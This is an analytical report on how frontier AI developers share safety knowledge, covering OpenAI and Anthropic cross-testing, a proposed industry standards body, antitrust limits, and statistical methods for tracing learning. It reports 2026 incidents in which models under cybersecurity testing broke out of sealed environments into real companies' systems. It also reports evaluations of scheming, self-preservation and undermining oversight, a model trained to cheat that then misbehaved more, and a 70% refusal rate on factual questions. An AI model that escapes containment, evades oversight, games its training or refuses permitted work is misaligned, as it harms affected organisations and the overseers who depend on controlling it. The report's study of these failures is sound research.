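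This exchange protects the members' revenue as well as the public. US officials estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an unnamed person familiar with their findings. The companies also argue that copied models may lack the safeguards that stop them from helping someone make a deadly pathogen. The companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying.

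Rivals have a commercial motive to cooperate against copying. A cheap copy of Claude can take customers from OpenAI as well as from Anthropic, so each company gains when the other catches a copier. Their willingness to share warnings about copying is therefore poor evidence that they would share a better way of detecting deception. If the Forum published the total number of threat reports, a researcher would need to separate warnings about copying from the rest.

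The exchange also aims to stop a spillover to outsiders, whose copies of a member's model can pick up some of its safe behaviour. If the companies succeed, members may learn more from each other while other developers learn less from them.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models. They relaxed some outer safeguards to allow the testing, and both published their findings that August.

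| Tester | Models | What it tested | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, resist attempts to get past safeguards, invent facts or scheme | Claude handled conflicting instructions well but resisted attacks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It declined up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |
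| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Flattery, self-preservation, help with misuse, and undermining of oversight | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse |

The 70% figure can be seen as good or bad. Claude rarely gave false answers because it often declined to answer, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. Each company could learn how the other had balanced caution against usefulness, and could see its own models fail tests it had not designed.

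It is less clear that either company became safer as a result. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-5, released that August, was better than its earlier models at avoiding flattery and invented facts and at resisting misuse. But GPT-5 came out only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on it must already have been under way. Neither company appears to have named a specific change it made because of the other's findings.

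The companies could get better evidence by running the same tests on their next models and comparing how much the problems their rival had pointed out declined with how much the others did. If the first group became 12 percentage points less common and the second 9 points, the exchange might account for the 3-point difference. Even that could overstate the effect, since a rival is likely to point out the worst problems, which a company would be most likely to fix anyway.

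*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have limited themselves to released models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They would also have had commercial reasons not to show a competitor their unreleased models. A flaw that a rival finds after release may already have harmed someone.

### What became of the plans of September 2026

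The two companies later negotiated a more formal arrangement, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would test the other's commercial models and keep none of the other's data. According to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, the proposal excluded unreleased models, and it was unclear whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. Neither company appears to have announced a signed agreement since.

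OpenAI did sign agreements in November with four outside evaluators, none of them a rival developer: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can get access to internal resources such as training data and source code, and that Apollo will examine some unreleased models. This is much more access than Anthropic would have had under the proposed deal.

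The plan for a standards body grew out of a proposal that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in July 2026. He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September calling for a slower pace of development.

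Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them.

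By December 2026, neither the three companies nor a major news organisation appeared to have confirmed a launch, although a secondary website claimed that the body already existed. The planned date had not yet passed, so the lack of news doesn't mean the companies had given up.

The White House Accord commits its six signatories to meet regularly to set safety standards. In December, they agreed with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and seven other AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, promising to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs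 international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Like the Seoul commitments, these promises could make companies' safety practices more alike and also spread one developer's methods to the others. Drafts and meeting minutes could show which company proposed each requirement.

### Reasons to withhold information

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or a loss to competitors. It therefore recommends that taking part in an exchange should not oblige a company to report to the government. The Forum's members have an interest in that recommendation, but the worry is reasonable. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Another developer might now hesitate to share written accounts of its own near misses.

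If exchanges are kept separate from official reporting, a company could tell its rivals about a dangerous flaw without telling a regulator, and the public may never learn how often such flaws occur. Researchers would also lose data, since an official report leaves a dated record that they might later obtain.

Antitrust law is another reason for caution, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to a joint test of models. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because a court could see it as competitors agreeing to limit output.

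Felstead argues that uncertainty about antitrust law can prevent cooperation that the law would allow. People familiar with the exchange on copied models, for example, told reporters that the companies were limiting what they shared because the antitrust guidance was unclear. The US government had withdrawn its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead would like new guidelines that protect safety research, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats.

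The companies disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for its safety work with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought the government would have to issue a narrow one. They may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind, because Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, but it would not clearly cover a joint slowdown.

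A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the Accord's provision for regular meetings might work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The provision may reassure companies that the administration will not prosecute them for meeting, but a voluntary accord does not change the law that private plaintiffs rely on.

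### Who gains from shared standards

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies writing them. Cohere's support for the Paris call is consistent with that position, although Cohere also competes with those companies and would benefit from lighter rules. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

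*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account by 李, describes worries that the safety body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers that release their models openly. Membership rules were undecided, and the first evaluations were not expected to include Meta or many open-model developers. These developers might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

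Audits could plausibly be a barrier for small developers because much of their cost does not depend on a company's size. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 5% at one that earns $100 million. The large companies can reply that a small developer's model may be just as dangerous as theirs. If the large companies published their tests, smaller developers could use methods they could not have afforded to invent. This would be a spillover open to everyone, whereas sharing tests only with members of an agreement would widen the gap between large and small developers.

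Shared standards can also make an industry look safer when no developer has learned anything. Suppose six of ten frontier developers already run a certain test, and a new standard requires it. If two of the other four can't afford to comply and leave the frontier, the share of developers running the test rises from 60% to 75%, even though no developer has started running it. A researcher who tracks only the developers still at the frontier would mistake these exits for the spread of know-how.

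## Public disclosures as natural experiments

A developer that publishes an account of a failure warns all its rivals on the same day, whereas a private exchange reaches only its participants. A researcher can then compare what the rivals did before and after publication. Economists call an event a natural experiment if it changes conditions for some people or companies and not others, much as a researcher running an experiment would.

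### Before and after a warning

An event study measures how behaviour changed from just before a dated event to just after it, and compares that change with what the researcher would have expected without the event. Researchers usually estimate the expected change by extending the earlier trend. The method fails if companies saw the event coming and reacted early, if something else important happened at the same time, or if the earlier trend was about to change anyway.

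Comparing the companies an event reached with those it did not helps with the last two problems. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Singh and Agrawal also used it for recruits' patents. In this invented example, developer A receives a private warning that a rival's models reached real networks during testing. Five other developers don't hear of it. The figures are the share of each company's cybersecurity tests that it monitors as they run.

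| Developer | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warned) | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| B | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| C | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| D | 40% | 60% | +20 points |
| E | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| F | 25% | 30% | +5 points |

The other five rose by 10 points on average, so the estimated effect of the warning is 40 − 10 = 30 points.

This is right only if A would also have risen by 10 points without the warning. Nobody can observe that, but the researcher can check whether A and the others had moved in parallel in earlier months. The warning must also have reached only A. If B's staff heard about it from a friend and improved their monitoring, the 10 points include some of the warning's effect, and 30 is too low. Finally, nothing else can have affected A alone, such as the approaching release of a model much better at hacking.

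A public disclosure reaches every company, so there is no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers can instead use companies to which the disclosure mattered less, such as a developer that runs few cybersecurity tests, but such a company probably differs from the others in many other ways.

### The 18-month rule for patent applications

The best precedent is a change in US patent law. Inventors could once keep a US application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventor's Protection Act required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published after 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) uses this change to study whether earlier publication spreads knowledge.

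They began with an event study. Compared with the trend before the law, later patents received between 3.8% and 19% more citations from other organisations. But the dot-com bubble had burst at about the same time, which could have changed the kinds of inventions companies patented.

Many inventors seek patents on the same invention in the United States and Europe. Since 1977, the European Patent Office had published applications after 18 months. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences to compare 316,563 US patents with their European "twins".

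Twins describe the same invention, so its quality cannot explain why their citations diverge. After the law, US patents gained 14.7% more citations relative to their twins over ten years, and 5.7% more over five years. Over three years they received fewer, so a researcher with only three years of data would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The counting method probably explains this early shortfall. The economists counted from the day a patent became public, which before the law was the day of the grant, and a grant usually brings a burst of citations.

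Hegde and colleagues got similar results when they left out patents from the year before the law took effect, in case inventors had anticipated it. A placebo test on patents from before the law gave no sign that some other change was responsible. As expected, companies' citations to their own patents did not rise significantly, since a company doesn't need a publication to learn about its own inventions.

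One weakness of the comparison is that Americans could already read the European twin after 18 months, so it works only if they often didn't. The economists found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which are published in Japanese, and this supports that assumption. Frontier AI has no such barrier, since Anthropic's staff can read OpenAI's posts within minutes.

After the law, the most similar patents became less alike, while more distant ones in related areas became more alike. This suggests that inventors who saw a rival's application avoided duplicating it. Learning can therefore make companies differ more. In the version published in 2023, Hegde and colleagues estimate the average gain in speed at about 1.5 years, compared with two in the earlier paper. They also report that companies whose patents had previously faced delays one standard deviation longer increased their research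 spending by 4%.

### April to September 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations' systems. The sequence was:

- April: The earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place, and nobody at the company noticed.
- May: Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.
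- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion by an AI agent the week before.
- 23 July: Anthropic began to review its past cybersecurity tests and stopped running new ones the same day.
- 24 July: Anthropic identified three incidents.
- 27 July: Anthropic told Irregular, the contractor whose test environment was involved, and notified the affected organisations.
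- 29 July: Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached a real website, as OpenAI (2026) later recounted.
- 30 July: Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the review, which had covered 141,006 test runs, and encouraged other developers to do the same.
- 4 August: OpenAI disclosed the Irregular case, along with a separate one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported to it the day before.
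- 5 August: Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, broke the news of Meta's case in The Information. Meta confirmed it later that day, The News reported.
- 31 August: Anthropic published a list of the changes it had made.
- 18 September: Bloomberg reported that Google had confirmed its case.

At first sight, one company published a lesson and three others took it up. The dates support part of that account.

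### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Anthropic names OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for its review. The review began two days after the disclosure and looked for the same problem, models reaching the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) gives the same reason, but it relays Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

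Anthropic might have gone on missing the incidents for some time. They had escaped notice since April, and the first two affected organisations that it reached had not detected them either. Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed just a sample of test transcripts after the event. If a review picked 10% of the runs at random, and always recognised an incident when it saw one, its chance of catching at least one of the six would be:

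1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

At 1% of the runs, the chance would be about 6%.

This fits the three conditions for a knowledge spillover. Knowledge passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic learned from it where to look, and Anthropic does not appear to have paid for it. However, some of the credit belongs to Hugging Face, which is not a frontier developer. It detected the intrusion on its own systems and announced it first.

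The time Anthropic saved is harder to estimate. On 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute noticed through its own monitoring that models were exceeding the limits of a test it had begun three days earlier. On 4 August, it reported that one of Anthropic's models had been involved. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, that report could still have prompted Anthropic to review its earlier tests, but about 12 days later than it did.

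The time saved may have been longer, because the institute had given the models internet access on purpose, so its report would have pointed less directly to tests that were supposed to be sealed. The institute may also have been watching more closely because of OpenAI's news.

### How the news reached the other developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all used Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. The four developers' cases involving Irregular had a common cause, which the company's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes as one underlying issue in its test environment. A critic quoted by The Record objected that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. The shared cause still matters for measuring how knowledge spreads, because it means the four cases are not independent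 evidence of how developers run their tests.

The contractor, Irregular, says it also warned the developers concerned in late July, and Meta said it had heard about its case from Irregular, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. So neither Meta nor Google needed Anthropic's post to learn that its own models had been involved.

Irregular, however, seems to have learned of the fault from Anthropic. Anthropic writes that neither company knew of it before the review, and Irregular says that it acted after working on the problem with a customer. Information probably passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, then to Irregular, and from Irregular back to OpenAI and on to Meta and Google. If so, OpenAI's disclosure helped it learn of another incident involving its own models eight days later, which would show that a developer can benefit quickly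 from publishing a failure.

Under the earlier definition, Meta and Google received a spillover from Anthropic if they paid Anthropic nothing for finding the fault. A researcher who looked only at publication dates would still get the route wrong and conclude that the two companies had responded to Anthropic's public appeal.

### Why the companies went public

A company that finds an incident must still decide whether to announce it, and that decision may have little to do with learning. By 24 July, Fortune was reporting that AI executives wanted OpenAI to release more details. Anthropic had started its review the day before, so this report cannot have caused the review, but public attention could have influenced the decision to publish. Anthropic also could no longer count on keeping the incidents secret once it had notified the affected organisations.

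Governments were also taking an interest. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) predicted that the breaches would intensify American efforts to make AI safer. On 7 August, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that she had serious concerns about Meta's safeguards (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Her letter came two days after Meta's statement, so it cannot explain that statement, but it could have affected what Google did later. Members of Congress from both parties also introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

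The companies' statements show signs of rivalry. Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways its own case compared well: it had looked for the incidents itself, and its newest model had stopped after identifying a target as real. Meta described its case as similar to those at other companies, which made it seem less unusual. According to WUWM (2026), Meta would not give more details of what its model had done, and its statement came on the same day as the preview of a new coding product.

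Meta also spoke only after journalists had the story. If Irregular's account is right, Meta had known for about a week, and The Information may have influenced the timing more than Anthropic did. Google had known for about seven weeks when its case became public. Companies can have good reasons to wait, such as needing to investigate and contact the affected organisations. Irregular says it held back its own report until its customers had commented. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August Irregular had declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. At that point, outsiders could not tell which companies knew and had said nothing.

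The date of a disclosure is therefore not a reliable measure of when a company learned something. A dataset of announcements would date Google's knowledge to September, although Google had known since July.

### Knowing about a problem and knowing how to fix it

A company can learn from a warning where to look for problems without learning what to do about them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes it possible to separate these two kinds of information because it explains what the company changed and why. Anthropic had paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Before restarting, it built a monitor that can block a model's action and end a test, and moved its riskiest internal tests into more isolated environments. It also asked outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the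 runs continuously.

Anthropic attributes most of this to its own incidents, which showed that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection. It credits OpenAI's disclosure with showing that the isolation itself needed strengthening, but not with showing how to strengthen it.

OpenAI's July post promised stronger protections but gave few technical details, so there was little to copy. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, five days before Anthropic described its own month of work. The report describes changes to OpenAI's research infrastructure, monitoring, model training and incident response. Both companies chose more monitoring and tighter isolation, but their security teams could easily have chosen these measures independently.

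Anthropic used OpenAI's published details of the Hugging Face incident directly in its research, and thanks OpenAI for publishing them. It had deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating, and it tested the model in simulations based partly on the incident. The model misbehaved more severely than it had before that training. This is a documented case of a developer adopting a lesson from a failure, although Anthropic used the lesson to study models rather than to contain them.

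Some of Anthropic's improvements began before the disclosure, as part of a company-wide security effort that started in April and at one point occupied roughly 150 product engineers. An event study that compared Anthropic's overall security in March and September would wrongly attribute those improvements to OpenAI. Anthropic says the effort had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so a study limited to evaluations would avoid much of this error.

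The other companies have given less detail. On 4 August OpenAI said it would review its approach to outside testing and bring together other developers and evaluators to improve shared practices. Meta said it was investigating. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published a list of changes comparable to Anthropic's.

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of models' actions and set up a team to challenge its own assumptions about containment. These changes could make tests safer for all its clients, even if no client learned anything. By late August, AI developers and cybersecurity firms beyond Irregular's clients were also reconsidering how they test models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026). A researcher therefore has no obvious comparison group of unexposed companies.

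### What six companies can show

Even with a clean comparison, six companies provide very little statistical evidence. A permutation test shows how little. It asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would appear if the warning had done nothing, and it works in three steps:

1. Assume that the warning had no effect, so each company would have changed by the same amount whoever received it.
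2. Recalculate the difference between warned and unwarned companies for every possible choice of who was warned.
3. Work out what share of these differences is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

In the invented example, the difference is 30 points for A. If B had been the warned company, the difference would be 15 − 15 = 0, because B rose by 15 points and the other five rose by 15 on average. For C, D, E and F it would be −6, 6, −18 and −12. A's difference is the largest of the six, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, while researchers usually want one below 0.05. The p-value would still be 1/6 if A had gone from 20% to 100%.

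With n companies, of which k received the warning, the smallest possible p-value is:

k! × (n − k)! / n!

If two of six companies were warned, the smallest one-sided p-value a permutation test can give is 1/15, or about 0.067. With three of six warned it is exactly 0.05, and with two of ten it is 1/45, or about 0.022. The test gives these values only if every warned company changed more than every company that was not warned.

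Anthropic's 141,006 test runs do not solve this problem. They show in detail what happened in one company's tests but provide only one example of how a company responds to a rival's disclosure.

The test also assumes that each company was equally likely to receive the warning. If A received it because it had asked its rivals about their failures, A's interest in safety might explain the improvement, and the p-value would mean little.

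Studying several disclosures would help more than collecting more data on one. Suppose an industry body had three reports of minor flaws to share over several years, and sent each one a month early to one of its six members, chosen by lot. If the early recipient improved the most all three times, the p-value would be (1/6)³, or about 0.005. The effects of each report would have to fade before the next was sent, and nobody should delay an urgent warning for an experiment.

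### Testing explanations against dated records

Process tracing instead examines a single case. The researcher works out what each rival explanation implies about the case, then looks for dated evidence, preferably from inside the company, that fits only one of them. A few documents can be more informative than thousands of observations if they distinguish between the explanations.

Applied to Anthropic's review, the method gives these results:

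| Explanation | What it implies | Evidence so far | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic learned from OpenAI | The review starts after 21 July and looks for a similar problem | It does both | The message ordering the review |
| The contractor raised the alarm | Irregular contacts Anthropic before 23 July | Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July | Correspondence between them |
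| Anthropic had already planned a review | Staff or funds assigned before 21 July | No public evidence | Work plans from early July |
| Anthropic wanted to look more careful than OpenAI | Managers discuss the comparison before the review | Favourable comparisons in the published account, written later | Notes of the decision to start |

The dates count against the second explanation. The last explanation is harder to dismiss. A company concerned about its image would take a risk by searching for embarrassing incidents, but it may have expected to find none. Anthropic could also have had both motives, if it learned about the danger from OpenAI and acted quickly because of competition.

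The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under another:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is true / chance of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic learned from OpenAI or had already planned its review. Anthropic's public credit to OpenAI might have an 80% chance of appearing if the company learned from OpenAI, and a 30% chance if it had already planned a review, since giving credit is polite and makes the company look responsive. The odds become 80 to 30, so the probability of learning is 73%. An internal message of 22 July that proposed a new review because of OpenAI's post might have a 40% chance of existing if Anthropic learned from OpenAI, and only a 2% chance if it had already planned a review. From even odds, that message alone would raise the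 probability of learning to 95%. These percentages are invented, and in practice researchers would disagree about them, but stating them shows which estimates they disagree on.

Outsiders would need access to such records. Anthropic and OpenAI have both involved METR in examining their incidents, which shows that outside review is possible. Those reviews concern what the models did. To trace learning, a reviewer would also need to ask who proposed each change in the company's practices, when they proposed it, and what they had read.

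### Putting limits on the share due to learning

A researcher who cannot fully separate the causes can still set limits on how much learning contributed, as with the eleven safety policies. In the invented example, A's monitoring rose by 40 points, of which 10 match the average rise elsewhere. That leaves at most 30 points for the warning. Suppose the researcher can use A's records to trace 12 of those points to a monitoring tool that A's engineers built from the description in the warning. The other 18 came after the board read the warning and also worried about A's reputation, and nobody can divide them between learning and reputation. Learning then accounts for between 30% (12/40) and 75% (30/40) of the rise.

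The upper limit assumes that nothing was reducing monitoring. If pressure to release a model had cut monitoring by 10 points over the same period, learning could have contributed up to 40 points. Because the limits depend on such assumptions, the researcher should state the assumptions alongside the limits.

At least one of the four developers in the 2026 events appears to have discovered its Irregular incidents because of knowledge from another developer. That developer is Anthropic, the only one that publicly names a rival's disclosure as the cause. Readers who do not accept a company's word about its own motives would put the minimum at zero. The maximum is four, because OpenAI, Meta and Google heard from Irregular, a contractor that had apparently heard from Anthropic. The true number seems likely to be near the top of that range, since Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after Anthropic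 contacted Irregular.

The same exercise gives a much less certain answer for fixes. None of the four companies appears to have said that it copied a safeguard from another, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is still four, because we can't rule out borrowing by a company that publishes little about its changes.

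## Whether knowledge from others makes a company safer

Anthropic probably found its 2026 testing incidents sooner because OpenAI had disclosed one first. It may not have fewer incidents in the future as a result, because a company can learn of a danger and do nothing, or respond with a fix that fails. In industries with longer records than AI, researchers have tried to measure whether knowledge from others makes companies safer.

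### The learning curve

A learning curve relates a company's results to its experience. Manufacturers have long observed that the cost of making something tends to fall by a similar percentage each time total output doubles. Applied to failures, and with other companies' experience added, the equation is:

F = A × S^(−b) × R^(−c) × e^(−dt)

F is the company's failure rate, such as failures per launch or per test run. S is its own experience so far, R is other companies' experience, and t is time in years. The other letters are what the researcher estimates:

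- A is the company's starting level, which is higher if it does riskier work.
- b measures learning from its own experience. If b is 0.32, each doubling of S cuts failures by 20%, because 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8.
- c measures learning from others. If c is 0.1, each doubling of R cuts failures by about 7%.
- d measures improvement that comes with time, whoever has the experience. Better equipment or a new law could cause it. If d is 0.05, failures fall by about 5% a year.

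It is hard to separate c from d because other companies' experience grows over time. Suppose that R doubles every year and that a company's failures fall by 20% a year, after allowing for its own experience. The company may be learning from others, with c at 0.32 and d at zero, or learning nothing from them, with c at zero and d at 0.22. Any mixture in which 0.69c + d = 0.22 fits just as well, so an analyst could easily mistake a general fall in failures for learning from others.

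The researcher therefore needs R to grow unevenly or to differ between companies. In a small industry, R hardly differs between companies, since each company's R is the industry's total experience minus its own. If the researcher also controls for effects that all companies share in a given year, that total drops out, and R differs between companies only because S does. The estimate of c then depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

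### Chips and ships

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, had unusually good data for separating a firm's own experience from that of others. They used quarterly shipments of memory chips by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. Early in a chip's life, a factory may have to throw away 90% of its output, and with practice the waste can fall below 10%. They defined a firm's experience as:

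E = own output + α × (output of other firms in its country) + γ × (output of firms abroad)

α averaged 0.28 and γ averaged 0.32. This means that a firm learned a little over three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one, and that costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of E.

If a firm has made 100 million chips and its rivals have made 900 million, then with both coefficients at 0.3 its experience is 100 + 270 = 370 million chips. Making another 100 million chips itself would cut its costs by about 7%, while another 100 million from its rivals would cut them by 2.5%. Yet 270 million of the 370 million came from its rivals, because together they have made nine times as many chips.

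Irwin and Klenow warn that the benefit firms gained from rivals might have come through joint ventures, staff moves or traded favours, in which case the learning was not free. They also had no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares.

A similar study of wartime shipbuilding, *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others* (Thornton and Thompson, 2001), found that learning from other yards may have raised productivity more than each yard's own experience did. One yard's effect on another was small, but as with chips, many small contributions can add up.

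However, rising productivity can make a company look like a fast learner even as its products become less safe. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, Thompson re-examined the records of Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker had risen impressively, but capital per worker had also risen, and quality, which he measured by a ship's chance of developing serious fractures, had fallen.

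### Rockets and trains

Studies of accidents bear more directly on safety. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared what organisations that launch rockets learned from successes and from failures. The study covered over 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Using logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of failure, Madsen and Desai found that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail than those without.

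They also estimated that after a year, organisations still had 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, 79% and 12% would remain after two years.

These figures describe what organisations learn from their own launches, but they suggest that a rival's account of a failure may be more useful than its account of a success. However, the organisations learned little from small failures. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, and NASA barely investigated because the mission had succeeded. The same fault led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven the following year.

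*Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) analysed the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aimed for, the railroad benefited less from its own accident experience and more from that of other railroads. Managers seem to look more to other companies when results surprise them.

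Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours*, studied how railroads learn from accidents. A railroad can analyse its own accidents, imitate another's response, follow an outside agency's recommendations after it investigates a particular accident, or obey rules that regulators base on many accidents. They found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that they learned from others' accidents through recommendations and rules. This study covers the same industry and years as the first, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

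Regulation makes the result harder to interpret. If a regulator requires new brakes after one railroad's crash, another railroad that fits them becomes safer even if nobody on its staff has learned anything.

### American nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The same problem affects one of the most detailed studies of safety after an accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then demanded redesigned control rooms and more training, and inspected plants more often. Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulated reports of operating problems and evaluated members' plants. By 1985 it had more than 400 employees.

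David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident*, studied whether 47 nuclear plants became safer. They counted unplanned shutdowns across 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, an emergency insertion of the control rods that strains the equipment.

A simple count of shutdowns per year would have misled them, because a plant that stands idle cannot have one. They instead estimated the hazard, the risk of an unplanned shutdown at a given moment for a reactor that has run until then:

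hazard = h₀(t) × exp(plant's effect in that period + effect of recent maintenance)

Here t is the time since the reactor last started, and h₀(t) is the usual pattern of risk as a run goes on. The plant's effect shows how its risk changed after the accident. With the average for 1976–1979 set at 1, the results were:

| Period | Average risk | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1985 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
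| 1986–1991 | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.56 |

David and colleagues argue that the plants' own experience cannot easily explain this. Plants usually improve quickly when new and slowly after about ten years, but these plants improved faster in the later period, when most were entering their second decade. The delay fits reforms that took years to complete, but it does not show which reform worked. David and colleagues say they cannot determine how much of the fall the reforms caused.

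If riskier plants had learned from safer ones, the riskier ones should have improved most, and they did. Twelve of the 15 riskiest plants improved significantly, against three of the 15 least risky. Part of this contrast comes from measuring changes in absolute terms. Risk at Palisades in Michigan fell 58%, from 2.13 to 0.89, which counts as a large improvement. Risk at Point Beach 1 in Wisconsin fell 62%, from 0.34 to 0.13, but the absolute change was too small to be statistically significant.

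Luck may also have exaggerated the contrast, since plants with an unusually bad first period tend to do better in the next regardless of what anyone does. David and colleagues reject this explanation because the best plants did not get worse. But that does not rule out luck, because a fall in risk at all plants could have hidden the decline expected at those that were merely lucky at first.

Unplanned shutdowns also did not reveal the danger that prompted the reforms. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest estimated risk of all 47 before the accident, although it had the same valve flaw that contributed to the other reactor's meltdown.

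### Other explanations for these results

Each study leaves room for causes other than one company learning from another:

| Industry | Rivalry | Regulation | Shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Possible. Fiercer competition lowers prices, and would look like learning if the model of competition is wrong | Less likely, though trade policy affected prices | Likely. Equipment makers can sell the same improvement to every firm |
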